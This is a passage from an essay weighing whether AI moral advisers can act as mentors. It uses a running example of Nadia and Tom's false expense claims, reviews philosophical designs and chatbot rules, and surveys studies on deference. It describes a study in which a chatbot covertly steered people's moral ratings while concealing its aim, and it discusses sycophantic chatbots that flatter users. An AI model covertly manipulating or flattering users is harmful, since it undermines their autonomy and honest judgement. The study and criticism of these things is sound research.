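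| Normal in other respects | Otherwise like an average person | Not a person, but works together with one |

Firth's observer is also the same for everyone. If it would approve of reporting Tom, then reporting him is right, whatever Nadia thinks. The adviser tells her only that, if she holds certain principles, she ought to report him. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this partly to respect her autonomy and partly because a working system needs some way to decide which facts matter. But even if the adviser were as calm and well informed as Firth's observer, it would give Nadia no reason to think its advice is right unless she already had good reason to trust her principles.

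Suppose a user's main principle is to get promoted, and Tom is her closest rival. The adviser would look up when the promotion panel meets and recommend reporting him the day before. Giubilini and Savulescu would guard against bad principles with "moral filters", which moral experts would help to choose. A filter might, for example, stop the adviser from ever recommending killing or stealing.

Those filters wouldn't stop Nadia from reporting a fraud, because doing so breaks no basic moral rule. They would be more likely to affect Tom. If he asked whether to pad his expenses to pay for his daughter's care, the adviser could never say yes. Yet Giubilini and Savulescu accept that theft is sometimes justified, such as to save someone from starvation. They think such cases are rare enough to leave to human judgement, as long as users know that the adviser can't help with them.

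Volkman and Gabriels see a dilemma in designing a moral adviser. An adviser that only applies its users' values does little for people whose values are bad, but one that pushes users towards better values ends up deciding for them, at least if they don't already share those values. The dilemma seems less serious if the adviser can argue with users, as a friend can tell someone that her ambition is making her cruel and still leave the decision to her.

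Giubilini and Savulescu also expect surprising advice to make people think again. A user who chose utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, might balk when the adviser told him to give half his income to charity. He could decide to give a third, or conclude that he wasn't a utilitarian. Lara and Deckers suspect instead that people who get their advice from a reliable-looking machine will become even more reluctant to question the values they gave it. Nadia could also follow the adviser's recommendations for years without understanding how her principles led to them.

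### Robots that nudge

Other designs try to influence behaviour as it happens. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin have suggested, as an illustration, companion robots that encourage people to follow the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. Rawls argued that everyone should have the same basic liberties, and that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off and everyone has a fair chance of the better positions. Lara (2021) writes in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that the robots would use the same sorts of encouragement and discouragement people use on one another.

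Suppose one of these robots is in Nadia's office when she starts writing to the finance department about Tom. It lowers its head and remarks that his daughter had a bad night, and Nadia deletes the message. The robot has favoured the worst-off person in the story, but Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, not for expense claims. Another designer might reasonably argue that fair institutions depend on people keeping to the rules, and build a robot that encouraged Nadia to send the message. Neither robot would explain to her the argument behind its design.

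The philosopher Michał Klincewicz has proposed gentler prompts, based on the practical advice of the ancient Stoics. His robot might ask Nadia to separate what she controls, such as how honestly she deals with Tom, from what she doesn't, such as whether the firm sacks him. Lara finds this much less worrying because it helps Nadia think clearly, while the Rawlsian robot bypasses her reasoning.

The Rawlsian design also has a practical weakness, apart from the ethics of nudging. Nadia might delete the message because she feels sorry for the girl or because the robot makes her feel watched. A robot that measured its success by her behaviour would treat both motives as the same.

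### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers want a system that looks for weaknesses in the user's own tentative answer to a moral question, then leaves the final decision to the user. The system would draw on databases about science, language and logic and on advice from experts in ethics and argument, but it shouldn't favour any particular moral theory.

Suppose Nadia says that she should report Tom because theft is theft. Lara and Deckers list six kinds of help, which in her case might produce questions like these:

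| Kind of help | Question for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | How do you know that the money pays for his daughter's care? |
| Clarifying concepts | What do you mean by theft? Does taking a pen home count? |
| Testing logic | You thought it was fine to cover for a colleague who was late. What's the difference? |
| Testing plausibility | Many people would speak to Tom first. Why wouldn't you? |
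| Noticing personal limitations | You slept for four hours last night. Could this wait until tomorrow? |
| Carrying out the decision | If you report him, will you also tell the firm about his daughter? |

Lara's later version, SocrAI, would also help users imagine how other people think and feel. The aim is for users to understand other people, whether or not they sympathize, so Nadia might picture Tom filling in the form at midnight and still decide that he should lose his job.

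These questions are less neutral than they look. Telling Nadia what many people would do puts some pressure on her to do the same. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions, "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?", assumes that the user has contradicted herself. Lara and Deckers also want the system to ask for an ultimate criterion when a user justifies one action by everyone's happiness and another by respect for individuals. Many philosophers deny that such a criterion exists and think that people have to weigh several values case by case. A user who agreed with them might feel that the system was pushing her towards a theory she rejected.

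Lara and Deckers expect people to trust the system more than they trust human advisers, and they welcome this because it would make good arguments more persuasive. But the more Nadia trusts the system, the more likely she is to treat its questions as hints. If it asks twice whether she has thought about Tom's daughter, she may decide that it wants her to keep quiet.

Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee action. Nadia might conclude that she ought to talk to Tom, then avoid him for a month. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can't directly correct weak motivation, though they hope good arguments and vivid simulations of other people's lives will help. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that inspiring people to act morally motivates them more than telling them how to act.

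Lara accepts that the assistant will appeal mainly to people who already want to examine their lives. Tom, awake at three in the morning with a sick child, probably wants an answer. Berber finds it ironic that people turned to technology because moral education seemed slow and ineffective, yet the design that best protects users' autonomy is itself a form of moral education, with many of the same faults.

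### A group of mentors

The real Socrates had opinions, but Volkman and Gabriels complain that the Socratic assistant is more like a neutral librarian, and that people don't usually become wise by talking to someone who has no point of view. They propose instead several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that would argue with the user and possibly with one another. The user would remain in charge.

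A virtual Epictetus might tell Nadia to do her own duty and stop worrying about what happens to Tom. A virtual Confucius might tell her the story from the *Analects* in which a governor praises a man for reporting that his father stole a sheep, and Confucius replies that fathers and sons should cover for each other. Nadia could object that Tom is only a colleague. She would then have to say how close someone must be before loyalty outweighs honesty, which she might never have considered.

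Volkman and Gabriels thought in 2023 that such mentors might already be feasible, and anyone can now tell a chatbot to answer as Epictetus would. Researchers have also trained a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. Lang (2025) reports in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that readers could not reliably tell its answers from Dennett's own. However, sounding like Dennett is easier than judging a new case as well as he would have.

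The obvious risk is that users will pick whichever mentor agrees with them. If Nadia dreads confronting Tom, for example, she can consult only the Confucius mentor. Berber worries that hearing so many views may also leave people unable to decide, or convinced that no moral view is better than any other. Volkman and Gabriels accept that their system could make moral improvement harder, but think people learn to judge well by wrestling with difficult questions. They compare the mentors to interactive books and acknowledge that these aren't mentors in the full human sense.

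### A model of the user

Asking Nadia for her principles assumes that she knows what they are. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) think that people often discover their values by looking at what they have done, and that those values change. They propose iSAGE, a language model adapted to one person's writing and behaviour. Nadia might give it her social-media posts, questionnaire answers, conversation transcripts, calendar and email. It would then describe what someone with her history seems to care about and would therefore probably do, along with its reasons and level of confidence.

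In one example, Alex cares about her family but has a new job with long hours and a lot of travel. The system detects that she is visiting her parents less often and suggests a video call before her next trip. It can also show her that her behaviour over the past year has put career ahead of family, and let her decide whether she is happy with that.

An AI moral adviser that infers values from past choices might find that a user, Nadia, once left a job because her manager falsified invoices, but lied last year to protect a friend. It could infer that loyalty has become more important to her, but she may equally have made one brave decision and one she regrets. Recommender systems have the same difficulty telling whether a click reflects what a user values or a choice she regrets.

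Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge several risks. The system may ignore whatever it can't measure, and its description of a user may come true because she believes it. An environmentalist who learns how much she still pollutes might give up instead of trying harder. Giubilini and colleagues would protect the user's privacy by running the model on her own computer and asking for her consent. But Nadia's messages also contain what Tom told her about his daughter, and he hasn't consented to the model using it.

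### Present self, past self or the self one hopes to become

If a user's values change, a personalised adviser has to decide which version of the user to follow. Lang calls this the "anchoring problem". His adviser keeps two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the second.

Suppose Nadia said when she set up her adviser that she wanted to become someone who speaks up about wrongdoing, even when it is costly. Now it reminds her of this, and she replies that she no longer sees things that way, because loyalty to people in trouble matters more. Lang distinguishes three possible explanations:

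- The adviser misunderstood her from the start.
- Her values have really changed.
- She still believes in speaking up, but she is afraid of a scene and is calling her fear loyalty.

Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. If an adviser sticks to Nadia's original goal ("dropping anchor", in Lang's terms), it risks holding her to a value she has outgrown. If it accepts whatever she now says ("chasing the horizon"), it will help her make excuses. Training chatbots on user approval probably pushes them towards the second mistake.

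The adviser can't assume that reluctance is weakness. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. By his own standards he is weak-willed, but his sympathy for Jim is better than his principles. Nadia's reluctance might be cowardice or the first sign that her rule about wrongdoing is too harsh.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser would ask Nadia whether she ever really held the old value, what she felt when it suggested reporting Tom, and whether she had kept to the value before when it was hard. The more sudden, important and poorly explained a change is, the more explanation it would ask for. By default it would support the view she had adopted after deliberation, but remain open to her objections. If it still couldn't tell what had happened, it would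 leave its model of her unchanged and wait for more evidence.

This is more sensible than always holding firm or always giving in, but its test is rather shaky. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value points to a real change. But Huck felt guilty, and so do many people who have left a strict religion when they do something they now think harmless. Lang recognises that such feelings aren't proof, so the adviser would have to rely heavily on Nadia's own account, which is what it was trying to check.

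Even with a perfect solution, Lang's adviser would tell Nadia only what she would advise herself if she were more like the person she hopes to be, not what is right. It would advise an aspiring eugenicist in the same way. Lang thinks close questioning tends to weaken bad values, and he would also consider blocking the most repugnant ones.

Some choices may have no answer for an adviser to find. Lang draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that in a hard choice neither option is better and the two aren't equal, so the person has to commit to one. If honesty and mercy are like that in Tom's case, no amount of data about Nadia will show which she should choose, and her choice will partly settle what kind of person she is.

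### What today's assistants resemble

General-purpose chatbots reached the public before any of these designs did, so the companies that make them have had to decide how chatbots should handle moral questions. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Its post *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models follow a chain of command instead of deciding which instructions are good for society. If models did decide this, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Developers and users could override most of the guidelines in that version, within limits that OpenAI set.

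In design, this is close to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which applies the user's values within a set of filters. But a company with its own interests takes the place of the moral experts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Users also rarely state their principles, so the chatbot has to infer Nadia's from a few paragraphs about Tom, or from earlier conversations if it remembers them. This makes it a rough version of iSAGE as well.

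The chain of command also includes the developer who built the product, whom the philosophers' designs leave out. The developer's instructions rank below OpenAI's and above the user's. If Nadia asked an assistant that her employer had set up for its staff, she would be taking moral advice from a system that one side of the dispute had configured, and the employer may have told it to direct every suspicion of fraud to the finance department.

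Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own judgement. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 sets a few absolute limits but mostly describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, Claude may draft Nadia's email to Tom if she doesn't want to get better at writing such emails, but should help her practise if she hopes to learn to handle these conversations herself.

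Lang points out that a chatbot's advice about Tom depends on its training data and human feedback as well as its written rules, and that the advice can change with the wording of the question. Nadia might get one answer if she describes "a thief on my team" and another if she describes "a father who can't pay for his daughter's care". The adviser would then fail Firth's test of consistency, and Nadia probably wouldn't notice unless she tried both wordings.

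A general assistant can imitate most of the designs on request. Nadia could tell it to apply her principles, to ask questions without giving an opinion, or to argue as Epictetus and then as Confucius. If she just types "Should I report him?", she gets the kind of help the company trained it to give by default. That default most affects people who have never considered what kind of help they want.

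## Whether advice from a machine can make someone a better moral judge

Suppose Nadia takes a chatbot's advice to give Tom a week to own up, and it turns out well. Three months later she discovers that another colleague, Priya, has billed a client for hours she never worked, and the client is due to pay on Friday. If Nadia learned only that colleagues deserve a week, she will wait, and the client will pay the false bill. But if she understood that a week was reasonable because Tom could easily repay the firm, she will see that Priya's case is more urgent.

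A moral mentor would leave Nadia able to tell the two cases apart on her own, and she would have to need it less over time. Its judgement would have to be reliable, or she would learn its mistakes, and it would have to give reasons she could understand. It would also have to affect her motives, since knowing what to do about Priya is little use if she is too frightened to do it.

### Whether there are moral experts

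People readily accept that some surgeons and accountants know more than others, but many resist the idea of a moral expert. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) defend the idea in *Artificial moral experts*. They adopt a definition under which a moral expert either knows what people ought to do or can help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do.

A common objection to moral expertise is that there are no objective moral facts. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that even if morality is subjective, some judgements can be better than others, as in film criticism. Critics also point out that moral philosophers disagree. But doctors disagree too, which is a reason to ask more than one, and philosophers with different theories often reach the same verdict. Everyone has some moral sense, but some people use it better than others. Consulting an expert is compatible with autonomy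 because the person decides whom to ask and whether to follow the advice.

These replies make it plausible that moral experts exist, but Nadia would still have to find one, and ethics has no equivalent of a medical licence. Rodríguez-López and Rueda mention a man who often reacts in the heat of the moment and regrets it. He comes to agree with his friend's advice a couple of days later, so he has good reason to trust the friend's judgement over his own when he is angry. An AI moral adviser could build a similar record with its users. But a user might come to agree with the advice only because the adviser had changed her standards, as the recommender changed Bob's by showing him conspiracy theories.

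The philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes three kinds of moral expert: those who judge moral questions correctly more often than others, those who behave better, and those who understand more about the nature of morality. An ethics lecturer, for example, may be brilliant at moral analysis and still make false expense claims.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda propose Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant as a possible artificial expert. They think it could qualify even if machines can't really understand anything, as long as it helps the user understand by pointing out relevant facts and faulty reasoning. This is a modest kind of expertise, which a good textbook also has to some degree. It doesn't imply that the system's own verdict on Tom would be right.

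Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, doubts that anyone could establish that a machine's moral advice is correct. Researchers can check a cancer detector against confirmed diagnoses, but they have no agreed answers for checking moral advice. MedEthEx, an early system, learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on various cases, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the system could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its advice therefore predicted one person's opinion. Modern chatbots learn from a vast number of people, which makes their moral assumptions harder to trace but does not make them correct.

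Richter also worries that users won't notice those assumptions. Refusing expensive treatment to elderly patients may look sensible to a utilitarian who wants to ease the burden on a health service, but wrong to someone who thinks people deserve equal respect at any age. Richter cites research in which recent versions of ChatGPT gave mainly utilitarian answers to dilemmas. A user who didn't know this might mistake utilitarian advice for neutral advice.

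The lack of agreed answers is a problem for human advisers too, but some moral questions do have them. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for fun, so an adviser that approved of this would clearly be a bad one. Researchers can therefore rule out bad advisers more confidently than they can certify good ones.

### How people rate AI moral reasoning

In several studies, people rated AI moral reasoning at least as highly as human moral reasoning. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without saying who had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher than the human ones. In reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes the result to style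 and points out that the human explanations came from undergraduates.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 raters judged the AI's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a similar comparison between the column and GPT-4, in which raters, including scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful.

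These results are impressive for models that are now old. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to be sceptical of such comparisons, and there are good reasons to be. Raters can tell whether advice is clear, kind and well organised more easily than whether it is right. Someone who needs help with a dilemma may also be a poor judge of the answers. And developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, so a high rating may show only that a chatbot has learned to win approval. Nadia, for example, might rate a flattering answer higher than one that told her she was being a coward.

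Disagreement with ordinary people doesn't show a lack of expertise either. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but clearly different in 52 of the situations. These differences matter if the goal is to predict public opinion, but a moral expert should sometimes disagree with the public, as the opponents of slavery once did.

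Testing the reasoning itself is more informative. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and strong models' answers earned only about 60% to 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores understate how many relevant points the models can identify, because an essay need not mention every one. They had models write the lists instead. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included.

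Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After they had these rewritten, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One weakness is that GPT-5.4 decided which criteria needed rewriting and was also one of the models being tested. However, another model reviewed its changes, and GPT-5.4's score rose by only about a point more than the average.

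The results are good evidence that models can identify the considerations in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they give those considerations the right weight. Some very small models captured more than 80% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that listing them is fairly easy. Zhu and Lazar accept that models may do worse in messier situations, and cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A chatbot could therefore give Nadia an excellent list of things to think about and still be an unreliable judge of what she should do.

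### Why moral deference is troubling

If a chatbot did judge reliably, Nadia could simply follow its advice. Few people object when she relies on a doctor for the dose of a medicine, but many philosophers object when someone becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw together three explanations in *Rage against the authority machines*.

The philosopher Alison Hills appeals to understanding, a grasp of how a moral claim depends on the reasons for it. Someone can learn from an authority that stealing from a friend is wrong, but unless she sees why, she will struggle to judge a new kind of theft. This was Nadia's difficulty with Priya. She would also struggle to justify herself to the people affected, since "the app told me to" gives Tom no reason to think she treated him fairly.

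Iskra Fileva appeals to a duty to other people. Communities work out what is right together, and a person who defers leaves the thinking to everyone else. This might matter because a group can judge better than any of its members. If three people each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If all three follow an adviser that is right 85% of the time, they do worse as a group, even though the adviser is better than any of them. They do better by following the adviser if it is right 95% of the time, or if the three of them tend to make the same mistakes. But when everybody defers, there may be nobody left to notice that the adviser is wrong.

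The remaining explanation comes from virtue ethics, the tradition that descends from Aristotle. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue that a person who defers to moral advice may act as a generous person would without becoming more generous.

Moral mistakes are also harder to detect, as with Flora's doubt about ecosystems. Nadia can more safely defer on the factual parts of a moral question, such as whether the firm's rules allow Tom to repay the money.

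Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend some deference. If Priya's client will pay in ten minutes, Nadia may have no time to understand the reasons, and if she is furious with Priya, she may have good reason to distrust her own judgement. It is then sensible for her to follow someone she has reason to trust, and doing so can be her own free decision. They add that a person who cared only about her own moral understanding, and not about doing the right thing, would have a moral fault.

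This seems right, but it defends deference as a way to act well, not as a way to become a better judge. Rodríguez-López and Rueda also dismiss the fear that advice will turn people into "moral cripples", because nobody had data to support it. The studies of doctors and students who relied on AI make that dismissal look weaker, although they measured other skills. Even Rodríguez-López and Rueda oppose uncritical deference to an AI adviser, and they favour the Socratic assistant partly because it doesn't issue instructions.

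### Telling and inspiring

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai illustrate the alternative to deference with a conversation about the weather. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she can take his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but if she looks, her belief no longer depends on Rahij. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call this second kind of learning inspiration, and they want AI moral advisers to be "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines".

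Their argument starts from the premise that a person has morally improved only if her motives have improved, so that she is readier to give up something of her own for others. Rewards, penalties and orders can change what she does without changing her motives, much as the speed limiter did with the British drivers. An adviser that questions her and draws her attention to what is at stake may make her care more about it.

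A machine's advice can improve a user's moral judgment if she thinks about it rather than obeying it. Rephrasing orders as questions isn't enough to ensure this. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can still be an order, and a flat statement that steak is the right choice because it will give her the most pleasure can make her notice how weak her reason is.

A remark doesn't have to be sincere to be inspiring. In another example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back, and she realises that she has. So a chatbot could help Nadia see something true even if the chatbot doesn't believe it or know much about ethics. Still, Sonja would be more likely to check after a warning from a trained statistician. An inspiration machine therefore has to be credible enough for people to take seriously, but not so authoritative that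 they stop thinking.

Such an adviser might ask Nadia what she thinks before offering any opinion. It might then raise one thing she has overlooked, such as who will get the blame if an auditor finds the false claims, and leave her to decide. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that this conflicts with people's expectation that an assistant will make choices easier.

People also may not weigh the reasons an adviser gives them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that good reasons were no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, although absurd reasons put people off. Participants seem to have checked that the advice was acceptable and then deferred to it. Giving reasons may therefore not be enough unless the user has to do something with them, such as explain them back or apply them to Priya's case.

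The argument also leaves a gap between understanding and motivation. Nadia may see exactly why she should speak to Priya and still put it off until Monday. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who discussed a donation rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but neither kind changed what they gave. One conversation may be too little to change anybody's motives. Still, evidence that a design improves how people reason is not evidence that it improves what they are willing to do.

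### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called good judgement about what to do in a particular situation phronesis, or practical wisdom. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that AI threatens it even when accurate and fair. When a charity for police officers' orphans telephones, a generous person quickly weighs whether the request is honest, what she can afford this month, what she has already given and how this cause compares with others. If software decides whom to give to, whom to hire and who gets a loan, people lose practice at such judgements. Eisikovits and Feldman fear that people who make fewer judgements at work will also become worse at making them at home.

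This differs from the usual complaint about biased algorithms because fixing the bias would make the problem worse, since people will hand over more decisions to better software. Eisikovits and Feldman accept that the outcomes may be fairer, and that fairness may matter more to someone whom a bad human decision would otherwise have harmed. They think society should at least discuss what it is giving up.

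Yang replies in *Against Moral Deference* that artificial moral agents could cultivate practical wisdom under the right accountability structure. Much seems to depend on how people use a system. If Nadia asks a chatbot what to do about Priya and copies out the email it writes, she loses the chance to make the decision herself. If she writes down her own view, asks for the best objection and then revises her view, she gets more practice than she would have alone. Even a short conversation with a chatbot adds practice for people who would otherwise never have thought about the matter.

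Eisikovits and Feldman's argument is therefore stronger against systems that make decisions, such as automated hiring, than against systems that converse. But the lazy way to use a chatbot is also the quickest, and it will tempt people who are tired or frightened. The Turkish students learned less with an ordinary chatbot, but a version that gave hints largely prevented this, so designers probably can't rely on users' willpower to make them use a chatbot well.

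Russo (2026), in *Implementing Wisdom. Machines, Phronesis, and the Good Life*, says that machine learning can help people with practical judgement only if they have cultivated their own wisdom in the meantime. If so, AI advice may benefit experienced people most. A forty-year-old who has handled many quarrels can recognise a bad suggestion, but a fifteen-year-old may be learning from the chatbot what a good one looks like.

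### Whether a mentor has to be one of us

An older colleague who had once reported a friend could advise Nadia with firsthand knowledge of how hard it is, which no list of considerations contains. If his advice turned out to be cruel, she could reproach him, and he could apologise or try to put things right. Some philosophers think a mentor needs this kind of standing, which a machine lacks.

In *Artificial moral agents*, Fossa (2018) asks whether such machines are "moral mentors or sensible tools". He contrasts a Continuity Approach, which treats artificial and human moral agents as essentially alike, with a Discontinuity Approach, which stresses that machines are human products. If the two kinds of agent are alike, a morally superior machine could presumably teach people. Fossa thinks researchers trying to build morality into machines have to assume continuity, but he favours the Discontinuity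 Approach because it gives a clearer view of what the machines are and how to handle the moral problems they raise.

Many people seem to agree with him. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* notes that people do not treat AI as a true moral agent and instead blame its designers for its wrongs. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that people may be reluctant to entrust moral decisions to a system they believe cannot fully think and feel.

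Popular opinion doesn't settle whether an adviser needs standing, and books are a difficult case for the view that one does. Epictetus has been dead for almost 1,900 years and can't answer for his advice, yet people still learn from him. Rahij's joke helped Sonja even though he didn't know her statistics were wrong. If Nadia tests a reason and finds that it holds, it hardly matters who offered it.

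Richter argues that people should not easily defer to AI because it cannot bear responsibility. A company can pay compensation for bad advice, but that is different from having an adviser who regrets it. This lack of standing matters much more when someone takes advice on trust, so it should count less against a system that relies less on deference.

The older colleague's encouragement is harder for a chatbot to replace. He shows by his own example that a person can report a friend and get through it. A chatbot can't do that because it has never had a friend to lose, but it could tell Nadia about people who have done this, or suggest that she talk to the colleague.

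A good mentor also has to disagree with the learner at times. Richter thinks that critical judgement develops through resistance, as when a teacher or friend questions one's ideas, and that sycophantic chatbots remove this resistance. Providing it doesn't require consciousness or moral agency, so developers could train a chatbot to do so, though users might well rate that chatbot lower.

### When "mentor" would be the right word

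A system that isn't human can be a mentor, but only if its users change in lasting ways. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call the removal of an adviser "decoupling", and they object that users of authority machines would be no better after it than before. The evidence that a system is Nadia's mentor should come from what she does after decoupling.

| What a mentor has to provide | What to look for once the system is off |
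|---|---|
| Reliable judgement | Nadia gets clear cases right, and irrelevant details don't sway her |
| Reasons she can grasp | She can explain to Tom why she gave him a week, and to Priya why she won't |
| Better motives | She confronts Priya although nobody would know if she kept quiet |
| Growing independence | She notices a problem without a prompt, and rejects bad advice from the next chatbot she tries |

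Researchers could use the British speed trial as a model and observe people before they had the adviser, while they used it and for several months after losing it. They would have to record behaviour as well as opinions, since drivers in the trial reported an improvement that the cars' data did not show. They would also need a comparison group that discussed its problems with friends, because people may grow wiser over a year without any software.

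Nadia could become independent and still ask for advice. Wise people consult others about hard cases, and she might reasonably return to the system when she faced something new. But she would already have her own view and be able to say what would change it. If she still had to ask whether each new colleague deserved a week, the system would only be advising her, however good its answers were.

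## What studies show about AI's effect on moral judgement

A conversation with a chatbot could change how wrong Nadia thinks Tom's false claims are, what she does about them, or how she judges colleagues for years afterwards. Any of these can change without the others. She might decide the fraud is less serious than she thought but still report him, or keep her opinion but become too afraid to act on it. Researchers have mostly measured opinions using rating scales, often within minutes of the conversation, so the evidence is better for opinions than for conduct or lasting change.

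### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight everyday wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes his relative although she does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

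If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure he was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness and drew attention to irreversible harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
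|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions. Among all 47 people, the chatbot's arguments for leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later the average was 6.81.

The chatbot had much less effect on participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. It shifted these ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared after two weeks. This may be because its instructions had mentioned only immorality. Still, a person can apparently come to think worse of the manager without wanting him punished more.

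The chatbot worked mainly by asking questions. Its instructions were to be respectful, restate the person's own reasons, offer a comparison or two and end each turn with a question, without revealing which way it was pushing. Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant would behave very similarly, so an adviser can steer people even while politely asking them questions.

The participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that the participants didn't notice the steering. This is weak evidence, because people can like a friend who is obviously trying to persuade them.

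### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average the next time. Suppose 300 people all really think an act is a 5, but on any given day 100 of them say 4, 100 say 5 and 100 say 6. Researchers assign a lenient chatbot to everyone who said 6 and a strict one to everyone who said 4. Even if neither chatbot has any effect, each group will average about 5 the next time, so the lenient chatbot will seem to have lowered ratings by a point and the strict one to have raised them by a point.

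The control rounds, in which the chatbot talked about dogs and cats, don't rule this out. Their average rating started at 5.4, near the middle, so high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up could cancel out. The study's overall measure of persuasion has a similar flaw. It counts a fall from 8 to 6 as +0.25 if the chatbot was arguing for leniency, but as −0.25 if it was talking about pets. The same downward drift therefore raises the score in the leniency rounds and lowers it in the control rounds.

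Teng and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by splitting the control ratings into those above and below 5. Neither group changed significantly over five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot argued against did. This is fairly good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. But discussing the act gave people a reason to reconsider their rating, while those who talked about dogs and cats may have just repeated the number they remembered. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side.

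The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. After two weeks, the high control ratings had also fallen significantly, although nobody had tried to lower them. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly where they were, which the researchers take as a sign of lasting persuasion. But they base this on comparing the second rating with the third. To show that the effect lasted, they would need to test whether ratings fell more between the first and the third when the chatbot had argued for leniency than when it hadn't, and they do not report that test. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further shifts were not statistically significant.

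Randomly assigning which way the chatbot argued would have solved most of this problem. If it had argued for strictness with a random half of the people who gave high ratings, and their ratings had gone up, regression to the mean could not explain the increase.

### Scripted answers from people and machines

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that many people will go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted his experiment to moral dilemmas. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups of about 41 and gave them 18 dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railcar from killing five others. One group answered alone. Another answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice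 that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning with each answer.

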